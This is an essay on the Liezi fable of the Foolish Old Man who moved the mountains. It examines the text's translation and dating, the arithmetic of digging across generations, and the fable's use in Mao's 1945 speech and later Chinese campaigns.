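# The Foolish Old Man Who Moved the Mountains: a Chinese Parable of Work Across Generations

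## The story in the Liezi and what it meant there

"The Foolish Old Man Who Moved the Mountains" (愚公移山, *Yugong yi shan*) is a Chinese fable about a man of almost ninety who sets out to dig away two mountains and expects his descendants to finish the job. It comes from the fifth chapter of the *Liezi*, a book of stories, sayings and short essays that is one of the three classics of Daoist philosophy, along with the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Daoists seek to understand the Way, the course that all things naturally follow, and to live in accord with it. Chinese speakers today use the fable's title as a set phrase for getting through an enormous task by persistence, and Mao Zedong's 1945 retelling made the story part of Chinese politics. The original is only about three hundred characters long. In it, the family never finishes the work, which may surprise readers who know only the proverb.

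The digger is Yugong, the Foolish Old Man of North Mountain. The neighbour who mocks him is Zhisou, the Wise Old Man of River Bend. Graham (1960) calls them Mister Simple and Old Wiseacre in *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, a translation of the whole book. "Wiseacre" reveals the irony early. The Chinese *zhi* is an ordinary word for wise, so a reader of the original has to work out from the story that the label is wrong.

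### The plot

The mountains Taihang and Wangwu cover an area seven hundred *li* square (a *li* is a little under half a kilometre) and rise ten thousand *ren* (a *ren* is seven or eight feet). Yugong lives facing them. He is annoyed that their northern side blocks the road and forces a long detour on every journey out and back. He calls the household together and proposes that they all do what they can to level the high ground, until a straight road runs to the south of the Yu region and the south bank of the Han River. Everyone agrees.

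His wife then asks how he can move Taihang and Wangwu when he hasn't the strength to take down even a small hill, and where he will put the earth and stones. The others say they will throw them into the edge of the Bohai, the gulf on China's north-east coast. Nobody answers her first question until Zhisou asks it again, less kindly.

Yugong, his son and his grandson break rock, dig earth and haul it all to the sea in baskets. A neighbour's widow has a small boy, born after his father's death and just losing his milk teeth, who skips over to help. The sea is so far away that the season changes from hot to cold before they return from their first trip.

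Zhisou laughs and tries to stop them. He tells Yugong that the plan is very unwise, because with the little strength he has left at the end of his life he could not damage a blade of grass on the mountain, let alone the soil and rock. Yugong sighs and tells him that his mind is too rigid to get through to, and that the widow's little child has more sense. People remember the story for what Yugong says next. He will die, but his sons will have sons, and those sons will have sons, without end. The mountains "will get no bigger", so he sees no reason why levelling them should be any trouble. Zhisou has no answer.

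Spirits who carry snakes in their hands hear about the digging, become frightened, and report it to God (*Di*, the high god of ancient Chinese religion). Yugong's sincerity moves God, who orders the two sons of a giant called Kua'e to carry the mountains away on their backs. One son sets his mountain down in the east of the far north, the other in the south of Yong, well to the west. Since then no ridge has stood between Ji in the north and the south bank of the Han.

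### What the spirits feared

The meaning of this ending depends partly on the translation. In Graham's, the spirits fear that Yugong "would not give up", so they are alarmed because they believe he will do what he says. In an English version from about half a century earlier, they fear that the work might never be finished. There the spirits more or less share Zhisou's doubts, and God steps in out of something like pity for a hopeless project.

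The Chinese text, which a Hong Kong school edition prints as *愚公移山* by 列子 (Liezi), has 懼其不已也. *Ju* means "fear", *qi* refers back to the old man or his digging, and *bu yi* means "not stop". One can stretch this to "would not come to an end", which is presumably how the earlier translator arrived at his version, but Graham gives the plain sense, that the spirits were afraid Yugong would keep going. Graham adds that they are *mountain* spirits, where the Chinese mentions only the snakes. This is a reasonable guess, since spirits who lived on the mountains would have most to lose. Their fear does not show that they expected Yugong to finish, since they could dread his constant digging either way.

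The other word is *cheng* (誠), the quality in Yugong that moves God. Graham translates it as "sincerity". The older version has "simple faith", which makes Yugong sound more devout than he is, since he never prays, asks for help or shows any sign of expecting it. *Cheng* here is closer to wholeheartedness, in that he means what he says and acts on it. The narrator does not mention how much rock the family had moved by then, and gives neither the amount nor the argument about descendants as God's reason.

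### The man and the book

The *Liezi* is named after the philosopher Lie Yukou, or Master Lie. Steve Coutinho's article "Liezi" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects what ancient writers said about him. He lived in a game preserve in the state of Zheng until famine drove him to the state of Wei, he studied under a Master Hu, and according to the *Zhuangzi* he could fly for fifteen days at a time. Graham found that some indications put him around 600 BCE and others around 400 BCE. Cleary (2009) writes in *The Book of Master Lie* that even his existence is unproven. He does not appear in the chapter that contains the fable.

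Liu Xiang, a scholar of the first century BCE, wrote that he had cut a mass of Liezi material down to eight chapters. If that edition existed, it is lost. Every copy now in use goes back to Zhang Zhan, who edited the text and wrote a commentary on it around 370 CE. Zhou Daxing (周大興) summarises Zhang's account of the text's survival in *《列子‧天瑞篇》的有生有化、不生不化說*, an article on the book's opening chapter. Zhang's family had once owned all eight chapters, but after the wars of the Yongjia period, early in the fourth century, they had only two and the table of contents. The rest came from partial copies in other people's houses, one of them belonging to a son-in-law of the philosopher Wang Bi, and the pieces had to be compared and fitted together. The fifth chapter, which contains the fable, was not one of the two the family still had, so if Zhang's account is true, the fable came to him from another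 household's copy.

Many scholars have not believed Zhang. Liu Zongyuan raised doubts about the book as early as the Tang dynasty, and in 1927 Liang Qichao suggested that Zhang had forged it himself. When Graham published his translation, most scholars in China thought the book dated from as late as 300 CE, and he was inclined to agree.

Mou Zhongjian's (牟鍾鑒) *《列子》與《列子注》之我見* ("My View of the Liezi and the Liezi Commentary") sets out the evidence for a date around then. Some of the vocabulary does not occur in books from before the Qin unification of 221 BCE, and a few expressions were common only in the centuries after the Han. The account of King Mu's journey to the west draws on a text recovered from an ancient tomb late in the third century CE. The jade-cutting knife and the fireproof cloth (asbestos) belong to stories about Emperor Wen of Wei, who reigned in the 220s. The knife and the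 cloth appear at the end of the chapter that contains the fable, so somebody was still working on that chapter in the third century or later.

Mou does not think Zhang Zhan put the book together, because Zhang keeps disagreeing with it in his notes. The chapter on fate recommends letting things take their course, while Zhang looks for a middle way between fate and effort. Another chapter accuses the sage kings Yao and Shun of only pretending to offer up the throne, and Zhang defends them. A forger could have invented these disagreements to hide his role, but that seems unlikely. In Mou's view, the philosophy is that of the Jin dynasty (266–420), but parts of the material survive from an older, lost *Liezi*. The second point seems safe, since roughly a quarter of the text also appears in other early works, as Coutinho notes, and a list of thinkers compiled in the third century BCE already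 includes a Master Lie who prized emptiness.

None of this dates the fable itself, which could be an old folk tale that a compiler picked up around 300 CE or the compiler's own invention. Some reference works report that Liu Xiang retold it in his *Garden of Stories*, some three centuries before the book we have, but the Yugong of that collection belongs to a different tale, which involves no digging. In it, Duke Huan of Qi rides into a "Valley of Mr Fool" while hunting and meets the old man it was named after, who had let a youth talk him out of his own colt.

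### A chapter against common sense

The fifth chapter, "The Questions of Tang", opens with an emperor asking whether there have always been things and whether space has a limit. Graham describes the chapter as a prolonged attack on people who don't realize how limited everyday knowledge is. The chapter then moves from infinity to myths, monstrous animals, the customs of remote peoples, and tall stories about anglers, musicians and charioteers. It ends with the knife and the asbestos cloth because sensible people had wrongly refused to believe in them.

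Mountains move once in the Liezi before Yugong appears. Five mountains, the homes of immortals, float loose in the eastern sea until God sends fifteen giant turtles to hold them up in shifts of sixty thousand years. A giant then hooks six of the turtles in a single cast, and two of the mountains drift north and sink. A few lines later, the text describes a tree whose spring lasts eight thousand years and gnats that hatch in the rain and die when they see the sun. Insects too small for the sharpest eyes settle on a mosquito's eyelash, yet the Yellow Emperor, after fasting for three months, sees them as massive as a mountain range. Just before the fable, the speaker asks how he could know whether things are large or small, long or short.

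This is the chapter's other theme, which Graham calls the relativity of judgements: a thing is big beside one neighbour and small beside another. He adds that the theme drops out of sight early on, so it would be a mistake to read the fable only as an illustration of it. Still, the fable follows several pages that unsettle the reader's sense of scale, and it opens with the measurements of two mountains. They are hopelessly big for one old man but not for an endless line of descendants, as Yugong insists. Zhang Zhan expresses a similar thought in his preface. In a passage that Zhou quotes in *《列子》與佛經* ("The Liezi and the Buddhist Scriptures"), Zhang counts among the book's main teachings that the huge and the tiny are not confined to one realm.

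The next story is harder to fit. Kuafu, "rating his strength too high", decides to chase the sun and follows it to the valley where it sets. He drinks the Yellow River and the Wei River dry, is still thirsty, and dies on the way to a great marsh in the north. His staff soaks up the flesh of his corpse and grows into a forest several thousand *li* across. The older English translation is a selection that leaves Kuafu out, so its readers did not see the two stories side by side in it.

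Zhisou accuses Yugong of the same fault, overrating his strength, yet Yugong gets his road and Kuafu dies of thirst. The narrator doesn't explain the difference. A reader could point out that Kuafu runs alone and wants to finish by evening, and that the sun keeps moving while the mountains stay put, but the compiler may have put the stories together for other reasons. Kuafu and Kua'e share the character *kua*, and Graham notes that some sources describe Kuafu as holding a pair of snakes, like the spirits who went to God. The link between the stories could be as loose as that, so it would be unwise to draw a moral from it.

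### Perseverance, folly and sincerity

Most people now read the fable as praise of perseverance, and the middle of the story supports that reading. Yugong answers discouragement with more work, and he frightens the spirits because he won't stop. Others in the chapter also succeed through patience. The angler Zhan He took five years to learn to land enormous fish on a single thread of silk. The musician Wen spent three years with his teacher without finishing a piece, but afterward his playing changed the seasons.

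This would be a strange moral for a Daoist book, though, if it were the story's whole point. In Graham's account, the Daoist doesn't impose his will on nature but moves with it, as a swimmer moves with the water. Zhan He, for example, lands his fish by giving and taking line with the current. Yugong's plan to throw the two mountains in his way into the sea runs directly against this approach, and it isn't what finally moves them.

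The text gives more support to reading the story as a reversal of "wise" and "foolish". The two names suggest it, and Yugong ranks Zhisou below a widow's child with loose teeth. A little later in the text, Confucius meets two small children arguing over whether the sun is nearer at dawn, when it looks bigger, or at noon, when it feels hotter. He cannot settle it, and they laugh at him for his reputation. In both stories, children see what the learned miss. Zhang Zhan's note on the fable also supports this reading. He contrasts people who want results within a day with the great man, for whom heaven and earth last a single morning and countless generations pass in a blink. Such a man works without calculating and does not care whether he or someone else sees the work finished. Zhang Zhan concludes that the fool and the widow's orphan are entitled to laugh at the wise man of River Bend.

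Zhang's comment is a fine one, but the great man he describes would probably not have lost his temper over a detour, as Yugong did. Coutinho goes further in the same direction. In his reading, great things come from attending to the here and now, need no long-term plan, and can happen "unwittingly, stupidly even". This fits the child who runs over to help, but not Yugong, who has a route, a place to dump the rubble and a schedule that runs through his great-grandchildren. Yugong wins the exchange by thinking further ahead than Zhisou, so the story reverses the labels "foolish" and "wise" without rejecting reasoning.

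Sincerity is the only one of the three explanations that the narrator states outright, and the only one that explains how the mountains were moved. The second chapter of the *Liezi* has a parallel story, in which a poor old man named Shang Qiukai believes every lie that a rich man's hangers-on tell him. He jumps from a high terrace for a promised reward and walks into a burning storehouse, unharmed both times. Confucius explains that a man of perfect faith can shake heaven and earth and move ghosts and spirits. The verb for moving ghosts and spirits, *gan* (感), also describes Yugong's effect on God.

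Yugong still had to dig to show his sincerity. Had he only announced his plan to the family and gone back indoors, the spirits would have had nothing to report to God as evidence that he meant it. But nothing in the text requires that the digging was on course to succeed. As far as the narrator tells us, the family had carried only one season's loads to the sea by the time the giants arrived.

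## Would endless descendants be enough to level the mountains?

Zhisou finds no answer to Yugong's reply, and as a piece of logic it is hard to fault. With the unspoken steps filled in, the argument is:

1. The mountains are finite and do not grow.
2. Each generation removes at least some fixed amount of them, however small.
3. The line of diggers never ends.
4. Therefore the mountains will one day be level.

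If the mountains have volume V and each generation removes at least d, where d is greater than zero, then n generations remove at least n × d, which exceeds V once n is greater than V/d. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property: any fixed positive amount, repeated often enough, exceeds any finite total. The size of the mountains and the weakness of the diggers therefore affect only how long the job takes. Zhisou's jibe that the old man is too weak to damage a blade of grass would refute Yugong only if it were literally true, because then he would remove nothing, however many generations repeated his work. But the family had already carried its first load to the sea by the time Zhisou spoke.

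Yugong mentions the endless descendants and the mountains that stay the same size. He doesn't mention the fixed amount, and without it the conclusion no longer follows. Graham, in his notes to the same chapter, quotes a puzzle from Hui Shi, a logician of around 300 BCE: take away half of a foot-long stick every day, and ten thousand generations will not use it up. Half the stick goes on the first day, then a quarter, then an eighth. The pieces never add up to a whole stick, so something always remains. (A real stick would be down to about the width of an atom within a month, but the puzzle is about length, which one can go on halving.)

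Even an endless line of descendants could fail to level a mountain in the same way. Suppose the first generation moves 2.5 cubic metres and each later one moves 1% less than the one before. The total never exceeds 250 cubic metres, about a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. The total can still grow without limit if the amounts decline, as it does when the generations move a full load, then half a load, a third, a quarter and so on, though the growth is extremely slow. Yugong only needs the amounts not to shrink too fast, and a fixed minimum is the simplest way to guarantee that.

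### Three men with baskets

The figures below for how long the work would take are rough estimates based on the fable's own measurements and don't come from any commentator. They assume the mountains are 700 *li* on each side and 10,000 *ren* high, with a Han dynasty foot of 23.1 centimetres, 1,800 feet to the *li* and seven to the *ren*. That makes the mountains about 291 kilometres across and 16.2 kilometres high, almost twice the height of Everest. A cone or pyramid has a third of the volume of a block with the same base and height, so if the mountains taper to a point, the family has to move about 4.6 × 10^14 cubic metres of rock and earth.

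In the story, three people carry the loads and come home once as the season turns, which a Hong Kong Education Bureau lesson plan on 列子 (Liezi) interprets as one return a year. If each carries about 60 kilograms of earth, together they move a tenth of a cubic metre a year. At that rate the job would take 4.6 × 10^15 years, more than 300,000 times the age of the universe.

真正的棒棒糖 (2010), a Chinese student preparing to debate whether Yugong should have moved the mountains or moved house, put the mountains at 234 trillion tonnes in *正方:愚公应该移山;反方:愚公应该搬家;我是正方 19日比赛*. At one trip a year and five tonnes a trip, the work would take roughly 50 trillion years, five thousand times the ten billion years that the poster allowed for the whole life of the Earth. This figure is about a hundred times lower than the one above, mainly because five tonnes is a generous load for three men with baskets.

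The fable's measurements don't come from a survey. According to CGTN's *Bird's-eye view of majestic landscape at N China's Taihang Mountains* (2024), the real range is over 400 kilometres long, and its peaks are under three kilometres high. Even if the real mountains held only a tenth as much rock as the fable's, the three carriers would still need hundreds of trillions of years.

The answer changes if the family grows. A crew that doubled every 25 years would level the mountains after about 47 doublings, or some 1,170 years. A family that started around 300 CE, when the *Liezi* probably took its present form, would have finished in the fifteenth century. But by the end the crew would number about 4 × 10^14, nearly 50,000 times the number of people now alive, and some 4,500 of them would have to stand on each square metre of the mountains' base. The crew would remove less than 1% of the rock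 in the first thousand years and half of it in the last 25.

The wife's question about where to put the earth and stones is also a good one. The Bohai holds roughly 1,400 cubic kilometres of water, and the fable's mountains have more than 300 times that volume. The family would fill the gulf early on and then have to walk further with every load, so they would move less and less each year. The student worried that the dumping would flood Tianjin and Beijing. Another forum member replied that the ocean is far too big for two mountains to matter, but the rubble would raise the sea by more than a metre if it were spread over the floor of all the world's oceans.

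### Mountains that grow

Geologists have measured the Taihang range and found that it is rising. This contradicts the premise Yugong was most confident of, that the mountains do not grow, which seems true to anyone looking at them.

*Present-day crustal vertical deformation characteristics of North China from dense GNSS observations* combines satellite positioning records from 1,406 stations between 1999 and 2019. The Taihang and several neighbouring ranges rose by 0.1 to 4 millimetres a year. Some stations in the Taihang area appeared to be sinking, but those stood on soil, while the ones on bedrock were rising. The researchers attribute the difference to groundwater pumping, which lets the soil settle.

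Twenty years is a short record for a mountain range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2013) examined a much longer period in *River Terraces Development and Significance of Neotectonic Movement on the Southern Margin*, a study of the Pingdian River at the range's southern edge. When land rises, a river cuts down into it and leaves its old bed as a terrace on the valley side. The team found four terraces and dated them by measuring how long their sediments had been hidden from light. They attributed the lowest to a change of climate and the other three to uplift. The land had risen at least 90 metres in about a hundred thousand years, in three bursts, at rates between 0.35 and 1.79 millimetres a year.

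Even the lowest of these rates would add rock faster than Yugong could remove it. A rise of 0.1 millimetres a year over the area given in the fable adds about 8.5 million cubic metres annually, 85 million times what the three carriers take away. The family would need about 250 million carriers to keep the mountains at their present size. With fewer, the mountains would grow as long as the uplift continued, no matter how many generations dug.

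Two points favour Yugong. First, the uplift rates don't subtract the rock that rivers and weather remove. Where erosion keeps pace with uplift, the mountains stay the same size, as he assumed. Mountain ranges can wear away in a few hundred million years without any digging, so the Taihang would probably disappear long before three men with baskets had visibly reduced it. Second, uplift hardly matters if the family keeps doubling. Over 1,170 years, uplift adds about ten billion cubic metres, or 0.002% of the total volume.

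Nobody could have told Yugong any of this, but the mistake is somewhat ironic in a chapter that attacks people for trusting everyday knowledge too far.

### Descendants who still dig

Yugong promises that his sons will have sons, but a great-grandson who only farms at the foot of the mountain continues the family without helping the project. Hong Kong's official teaching notes on 列子 assume that the descendants will inherit the old man's persistence. A moderator on the debating forum argued for this, saying that in ancient times children took over their parents' ideas as a matter of course, much as a company's staff take over a goal set before they arrived.

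Perhaps they did, but even a small chance of giving up adds up over many generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of carrying on the work, the chance of it lasting 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, is 0.99^100, or 37%. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 0.6%. The doubling family needs only 47 generations, so its chances are better, at 62% and 9% respectively. The family of three carriers needs about 180 trillion generations. For the family to have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of giving up could be no more than about four in a quadrillion per generation.

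These calculations assume a constant risk of giving up in each generation. Under a constant risk every project eventually stops, so the digging can go on forever only if the risk keeps falling. Hui Shi's repeated halving would help Yugong here. If the chance of giving up starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the risks add up to about 2%, and the family has about a 98% chance of never stopping. Some customs may behave like this and become harder to abandon as they get older. But it is at least as easy to imagine the digging becoming easier to abandon, for example if the fourth generation has never met Yugong and has found a decent path around the mountain.

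One forum member had a different answer, which was that nobody has to make every descendant dig, because an endless line will always include one or two who want to, and the others can leave or stay at home. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If each of a thousand descendants has a 1% chance of wanting to dig, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. The diggers don't even have to be blood relatives, as the widow's boy shows. However, this calculation is valid only if the descendants decide independently, and a famine or a war would stop them all at once. It also gives a crew of only about ten out of a thousand, so although the digging is more likely to continue, the family loses most of the growth in workers that made the task feasible.

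### Whether it is worth doing

Zhisou denies that Yugong can make a road, but he never denies that one would be useful. The Hong Kong notes describe Zhisou as a man who calculates costs and returns, wants quick results and has no interest in distant benefits. This goes beyond what he says in the story, where nobody asks whether a straight road is worth the labour.

In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 2*, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recalls an argument made by his teacher Paul Samuelson. If real interest rates (interest after inflation) were going to be zero or negative forever, Samuelson said, it would pay to level the Rocky Mountains just to save the little fuel that trains and cars burn on the slopes. This is Yugong's argument applied to benefits: a small saving that recurs every year forever will outweigh any finite cost. Bernanke uses the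 example to cast doubt on the premise, since he finds it hard to believe that rates could stay so low for long. With interest at 1% a year, a benefit that arrives in 1,170 years is worth less than one hundred-thousandth of the same benefit today.

Even at a zero rate, the project would have to be better than the alternatives, and the obvious alternative is to move house. In *中国文化阅读* ("Reading Chinese Culture"), Huang Jianbin and Ma Jimin describe a November 2009 comment in *China Daily* whose writer had told the fable to some German friends. One said that the old man should have moved his house instead of the mountain, which the writer took as a sign that foreigners don't understand Chinese culture. Huang and Ma report that French, Canadian and other listeners all understood the "real meaning", that success takes patience and hard work. But a listener can understand the moral and still think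 that Yugong should have moved.

The objection isn't particularly foreign, either. It was one of the two sides in a debate that a student, 真正的棒棒糖, was preparing for. The student had drawn the side in favor of moving the mountains, but wrote out the opposing case at length. The student wrote that moving house solves the same transport problem much faster, while digging takes workers from the fields, uses up the youth of one generation after another, and produces rubble that becomes a nuisance to people on the coast. The student added that a man of ninety who starts again somewhere new also shows plenty of courage.

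Some of the forum's replies to this are good. Nothing in the story suggests that the family stopped farming, and one trip a year could fit into the slack season. Moving would also be difficult, as the family would need land that nobody else was using and neighbours who would accept them. The main reply, which compares moving to a painkiller and digging to chemotherapy, is weaker. It argues that moving would leave the mountains in place, so they would always cut the family off from something, either the northern grasslands if they settled to the south or the southern scenery if they settled to the north. But Yugong never complains about the grasslands. He wants to get to the south of Yu and the far bank of the Han, and a house south of the mountains would bring him much closer to both.

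A better defence is that other people use the road. According to the Hong Kong notes, clearing the route serves everyone's long-term interest, whereas moving house would help only one household. This changes the comparison, since the benefit grows with the number of travellers while the amount of digging stays the same. But the story offers little evidence of other travellers, and Yugong is the only person said to be annoyed by the detour. The notes also cite the neighbour's boy, who runs over to help, as a sign that the plan served everybody, but in a later table he helps out of innocence, with no thought of gain. It is reasonable to infer from the road's length that it had other users.

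If the aim is a public road, a tunnel would take far less digging than levelling two mountain ranges. A tunnel four metres wide and three metres high, straight through the fable's mountains, would mean digging out about 3.5 million cubic metres, less than a hundred-millionth of the mountains' total volume. The doubling family could finish it in about 500 years, with a final crew of three million. Moving house would still be far easier, but the tunnel would give other travellers a road.

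The usual response to all this is that the story is not about engineering. The Hong Kong lesson plan asks pupils whether the events are true, then explains that a fable is an invented story with a point to make. The forum's moderator likewise told the student to stop fussing over tonnages and ask what the mountains stand for. This seems right as a defence of the fable, and objecting that Yugong should have moved house is a bit like objecting that tortoises don't race hares. But someone who sets the tonnages aside can't then use Yugong's success as evidence that a real project of this kind would work, or that it would be the best choice. The remaining moral is general enough to cover the other side of the debate. *Idiom-28-The Foolish Old Man who moved mountains*, a video from China's Center for Language Education and Cooperation, illustrates Yugong's spirit with, among other things, a programme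 that moves poor families to new homes.

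## Mao's 1945 speech and the fable in Chinese politics

The forum moderator who told the student to ask what the mountains stand for had many precedents. Since the 1930s, Chinese speakers have used the mountains to represent an invading army, a class system, drought and poverty. Mao Zedong's version, from June 1945, is the most influential, and many people know the story mainly through it.

### Before the speech

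Mao had read the fable as a student. Wu Xue (吴雪), in the magazine *Xinmin Weekly* (2021), reports that Mao's student notebook mentions another story from the same chapter, about an archer who trained his eyes until a louse looked as big as a cartwheel. Mao first used the fable in public in 1938 and 1939, when he told it twice in lectures at the Communists' military academy. The war against Japan had reached a stalemate, and he wanted to prepare his listeners for a long fight.

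The painter Xu Beihong had wanted to paint the fable for about twenty years before he did so in 1940, once in oils and once in ink. According to *Art with a message* (Lin, 2018), he was finally moved to start by the Burma Road, a supply route into south-west China that tens of thousands of Chinese labourers and engineers built with primitive tools. Many of them died on the dangerous terrain. Xu called the builders "modern-day Yugong".

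Xu was in India at the time, as a guest of the poet Rabindranath Tagore, and he used Indian men as his models. According to *A forgotten place*, from the International Institute for Asian Studies, the local workers impressed him with their honesty as well as their physique. Lin describes the pictures as having several muscular, almost naked men in the middle, hacking at the mountain, while Yugong stands to one side, turned away and talking to a woman. Xu had moved the emphasis from the old man to the people doing the work, five years before Mao did something similar in his speech. The pictures remain popular, and Chen (2025), in *Sketching a timeless tribute*, a report on an exhibition that summer, counts them among Xu's most celebrated works.

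### The speech of 11 June 1945

Mao told the story again in his closing speech to the Communist Party's Seventh Congress, at the Party's wartime base in Yan'an. Japan surrendered two months later. The Party had an uneasy truce with the Kuomintang, the ruling Nationalist party under Chiang Kai-shek, and both sides expected to fight over China once the Japanese had gone.

In *The Foolish Old Man Who Removed the Mountains*, Mao (1945) told the delegates that their task was to spread the congress's decisions and build confidence in "the certain triumph of the revolution". He said that Party members had to become resolute and unafraid of sacrifice, and that the whole people also had to join the fight "willingly and gladly". He told the fable to show how this could happen, then named the two mountains that lay on the Chinese people as imperialism and feudalism. He said the Party had long ago decided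 to dig them up and, if it kept working, would touch God's heart as the old man had. By God he meant "none other than the masses of the Chinese people".

In Mao's allegory, the Party is Yugong's family, digging with hoes, and the people are the god who watches, is moved, and comes to help. Mao then asks why the mountains could not be cleared away if the people stood up and dug alongside the Party.

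Mao's retelling is much shorter than the original, and most of his changes support this reading. He leaves out Yugong's wife, who asks where the rubble should go, and the carrying of baskets to the sea. He also leaves out the household meeting, so Yugong calls his sons and they start. The omission of the widow's small boy is more surprising, since he is the only outsider who joins in, and he does so gladly. Perhaps Mao wanted to save the arrival of helpers for the end.

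Mao also changes Zhisou's objection. In the *Liezi*, Zhisou mocks an old man's failing strength, but in Mao's version he says that "you few" cannot possibly dig up two huge mountains. Only descendants can solve the problem of age, but the delegates could solve a shortage of people by recruiting, which they were about to go home and do.

In Mao's version, Yugong still answers that his sons and grandsons will carry on "to infinity", but Mao adds a clause that is missing from the original, "with every bit we dig, they will be that much lower". This partly supplies the premise that Yugong left out, that each generation lowers the mountains appreciably. Mao then says that Yugong has refuted Zhisou's "wrong view", whereas the ancient narrator says only that Zhisou had no reply.

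Mao also leaves out the snake-carrying spirits, so the old man's unshaken daily work moves God directly. In a political allegory, the spirits would have to represent the landlords and foreign powers who stood to lose from the digging, and it would have been awkward for them to set off the rescue.

These changes alter how the mountains are removed. Yugong relied on time, though heaven moved the mountains before his descendants had to finish the work. Mao keeps the speech about descendants but hardly needs it, because in his application a crowd digging at once takes heaven's place. Multiplying the workers is certainly the better method, as the family that doubled every 25 years showed, but it wouldn't have been enough for the mountains in the fable. China had about 450 million people in 1945. If all of them had carried earth at the pace of Yugong's household, the job would have taken about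 30 million years.

Imperialism and feudalism have no volume, so this doesn't count against Mao. But it's unclear what it means to say that such mountains "cannot grow any higher", because political opponents, unlike rock, respond to the people trying to remove them. Later in the same speech Mao complained that the US government was backing Chiang against the Communists, and within a few years the Party was speaking of three mountains, having added "bureaucrat-capitalism", the wealth of officials tied to the Kuomintang. The Party nevertheless won the civil war in 1949, four years after the speech, so it did not need the generations of descendants that Yugong was counting on.

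### Required reading

The speech became compulsory reading in the 1960s as one of the Three Old Articles, or Three Constantly Read Articles. Lin Biao, the defence minister, did much to make the three texts canonical. The other two are "In Memory of Norman Bethune" (1939), which praises a Canadian surgeon who died of blood poisoning while treating Chinese soldiers, and "Serve the People" (1944), which commemorates Zhang Side, a soldier who died when a kiln collapsed.

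Reading the speech alongside two eulogies for selfless men changed its meaning a little. In the *Liezi*, Yugong sets out only to get rid of a detour. Next to the eulogies, he looks like a third selfless man, working for a road he will never walk on. One of the posters that the website Chineseposters.net lists under Yugong's name, from November 1967, urges the viewer to be a trailblazer "in the fight against selfishness".

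In October 1966, a few months into the Cultural Revolution, a *People's Daily* editorial called the three articles a required course for forming new communists. Schoolchildren learned them by heart. The passage with the fable also appears in *Quotations from Chairman Mao*, the "Little Red Book", in the section on self-reliance and arduous struggle. In India, Charu Majumdar's Naxalite movement used the three articles for political education.

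Mao had used the digging as a metaphor for revolution, but by 1964 officials were applying the fable to actual work on the land. A poster from October of that year, also on the Chineseposters site, tells farmers to take Yugong as their ideal and create fields with high and stable yields.

### The Third Front

The largest undertaking of this kind was secret. On 27 May 1964 Mao called in Deng Xiaoping and a few other leaders to discuss the next five-year plan. China was on bad terms with both the United States and the Soviet Union and did not yet have an atomic bomb. As the historian Covell Meyskens explains in *The Third Front Campaign*, Mao wanted to prepare for war by dividing the country into three zones. The First Front was the coast, the Second lay behind it, and the Third was the interior, where the state would build a military-industrial complex out of reach of enemy bombers, with its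 sites often hidden in the mountains.

Meyskens, whose book *Mao's Third Front* is the first history of the campaign, calculates that the Third Front received more government investment than any other development project of the Mao era and mobilised fifteen million people. The government did not officially acknowledge the campaign for more than fifteen years. Workers on the Third Front often had to read Mao's speech, and those building in the mountains could easily see how the story applied to their work.

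Most of the workers were not the volunteers Mao had described in 1945. Batson's *The reserve army of rural labor* cites Meyskens's estimate that 3.9 million came from cities and 11.1 million from the countryside, whom the state could pay less. Rural militias, which in theory were training to repel an invasion, also served as forced labour to finish key projects quickly. Many people probably believed in the work, but a militiaman's presence on the site is not evidence that he did, because he was under orders, whereas the household in the *Liezi* agreed to the plan before starting work.

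### The Red Flag Canal

Chinese writers compare the Red Flag Canal to the fable more often than any other project. It runs through the Taihang Mountains, which Yugong wanted to remove. Lin County, in northern Henan, lies on the eastern side of the range and suffered from chronic drought. In February 1960 its people began to cut a channel along the cliffs to bring water from the Zhang River in neighbouring Shanxi. The work lasted almost ten years, and Wu puts the number who took part at more than 70,000.

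The canal still carries water. Its main channel is about 70 kilometres long and feeds a much larger network of branches. By the usual official figures, the system could water about 36,000 hectares of farmland, and 81 people died building it, roughly one in every 860 who took part.

This is good evidence that a poor county could do something very hard with simple equipment and a great deal of labour. The timing makes it more impressive and more troubling, because the people who hung from cliffs on ropes to chip away at the rock were hungry. The work began in the middle of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country rapidly, and Henan was among the provinces that suffered most.

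The canal's builders resembled Yugong in their stubbornness, but their plan was quite different from his. They cut a narrow passage through the Taihang and left the rest standing, as he could have done by digging a tunnel. They had explosives and a surveyed route, and they expected to drink the water themselves. They succeeded partly because they chose a job that one generation could finish.

### Will and nature

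Many readers see voluntarism in the speech, the belief that organised human will can overcome material obstacles. Asia for Educators' *Commonly Read Speeches and Writings of Mao Zedong (1927-1945)*, a teaching collection from Columbia University, uses the speech as the main example of Mao's belief that sheer will could accomplish any task. Marxists usually use the word "voluntarism" as an accusation, because in classical Marxism the economy limits what politics can achieve at a given time.

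The charge of relying on willpower alone fits the 1945 speech less well than it fits what came later. Mao told the delegates that a determined vanguard was not enough without the people behind it, so he was counting on numbers as well as determination. He also rested his confidence on a theory of history, in which democratic forces were "the main current" in the world and reaction was only a counter-current that could never win. Still, he gave his listeners no way to tell which obstacles would yield to effort, and the fable he chose makes the man who raises that question look like a fool.

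The literary scholar Cai Xiang reads the speech more sympathetically in *Revolution and Its Narratives*, a study of Chinese socialist culture from 1949 to 1966. Cai sees in it the power of the people to remake their relation to nature, and treats it as one of the foundations of a socialist philosophy of the environment. In Cai's account, the story was popular in the Cultural Revolution because it showed how the impossible could become possible. Peasants whose families had lived with drought for generations had good reason to welcome that message. But Cai's reading describes what the speech came to mean, since the mountains Mao named in 1945 were political and he said nothing there about reshaping the landscape.

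In *Mao's War Against Nature* (2001), Judith Shapiro argues that the mistreatment of land and the mistreatment of people went together. Officials silenced experts, demanded results at impossible speed and imposed one model on places it did not suit. One of her cases is Dianchi, a lake beside Kunming. In 1970 the authorities mobilised huge numbers of people to fill in part of it and grow grain. The new fields were poor, and the lake suffered lasting damage.

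Another of Shapiro's cases resembles the fable, except that Zhisou is right. In the 1950s the engineer Huang Wanli objected to plans for the Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River because he expected silt to build up behind it. In 1957 the Party branded him a rightist. The dam began to hold back water in 1960, and silt filled the reservoir so quickly that engineers had to rebuild the dam to let it through. Unlike the mountains in the fable, which do not grow, the silt kept building up because the river brought more.

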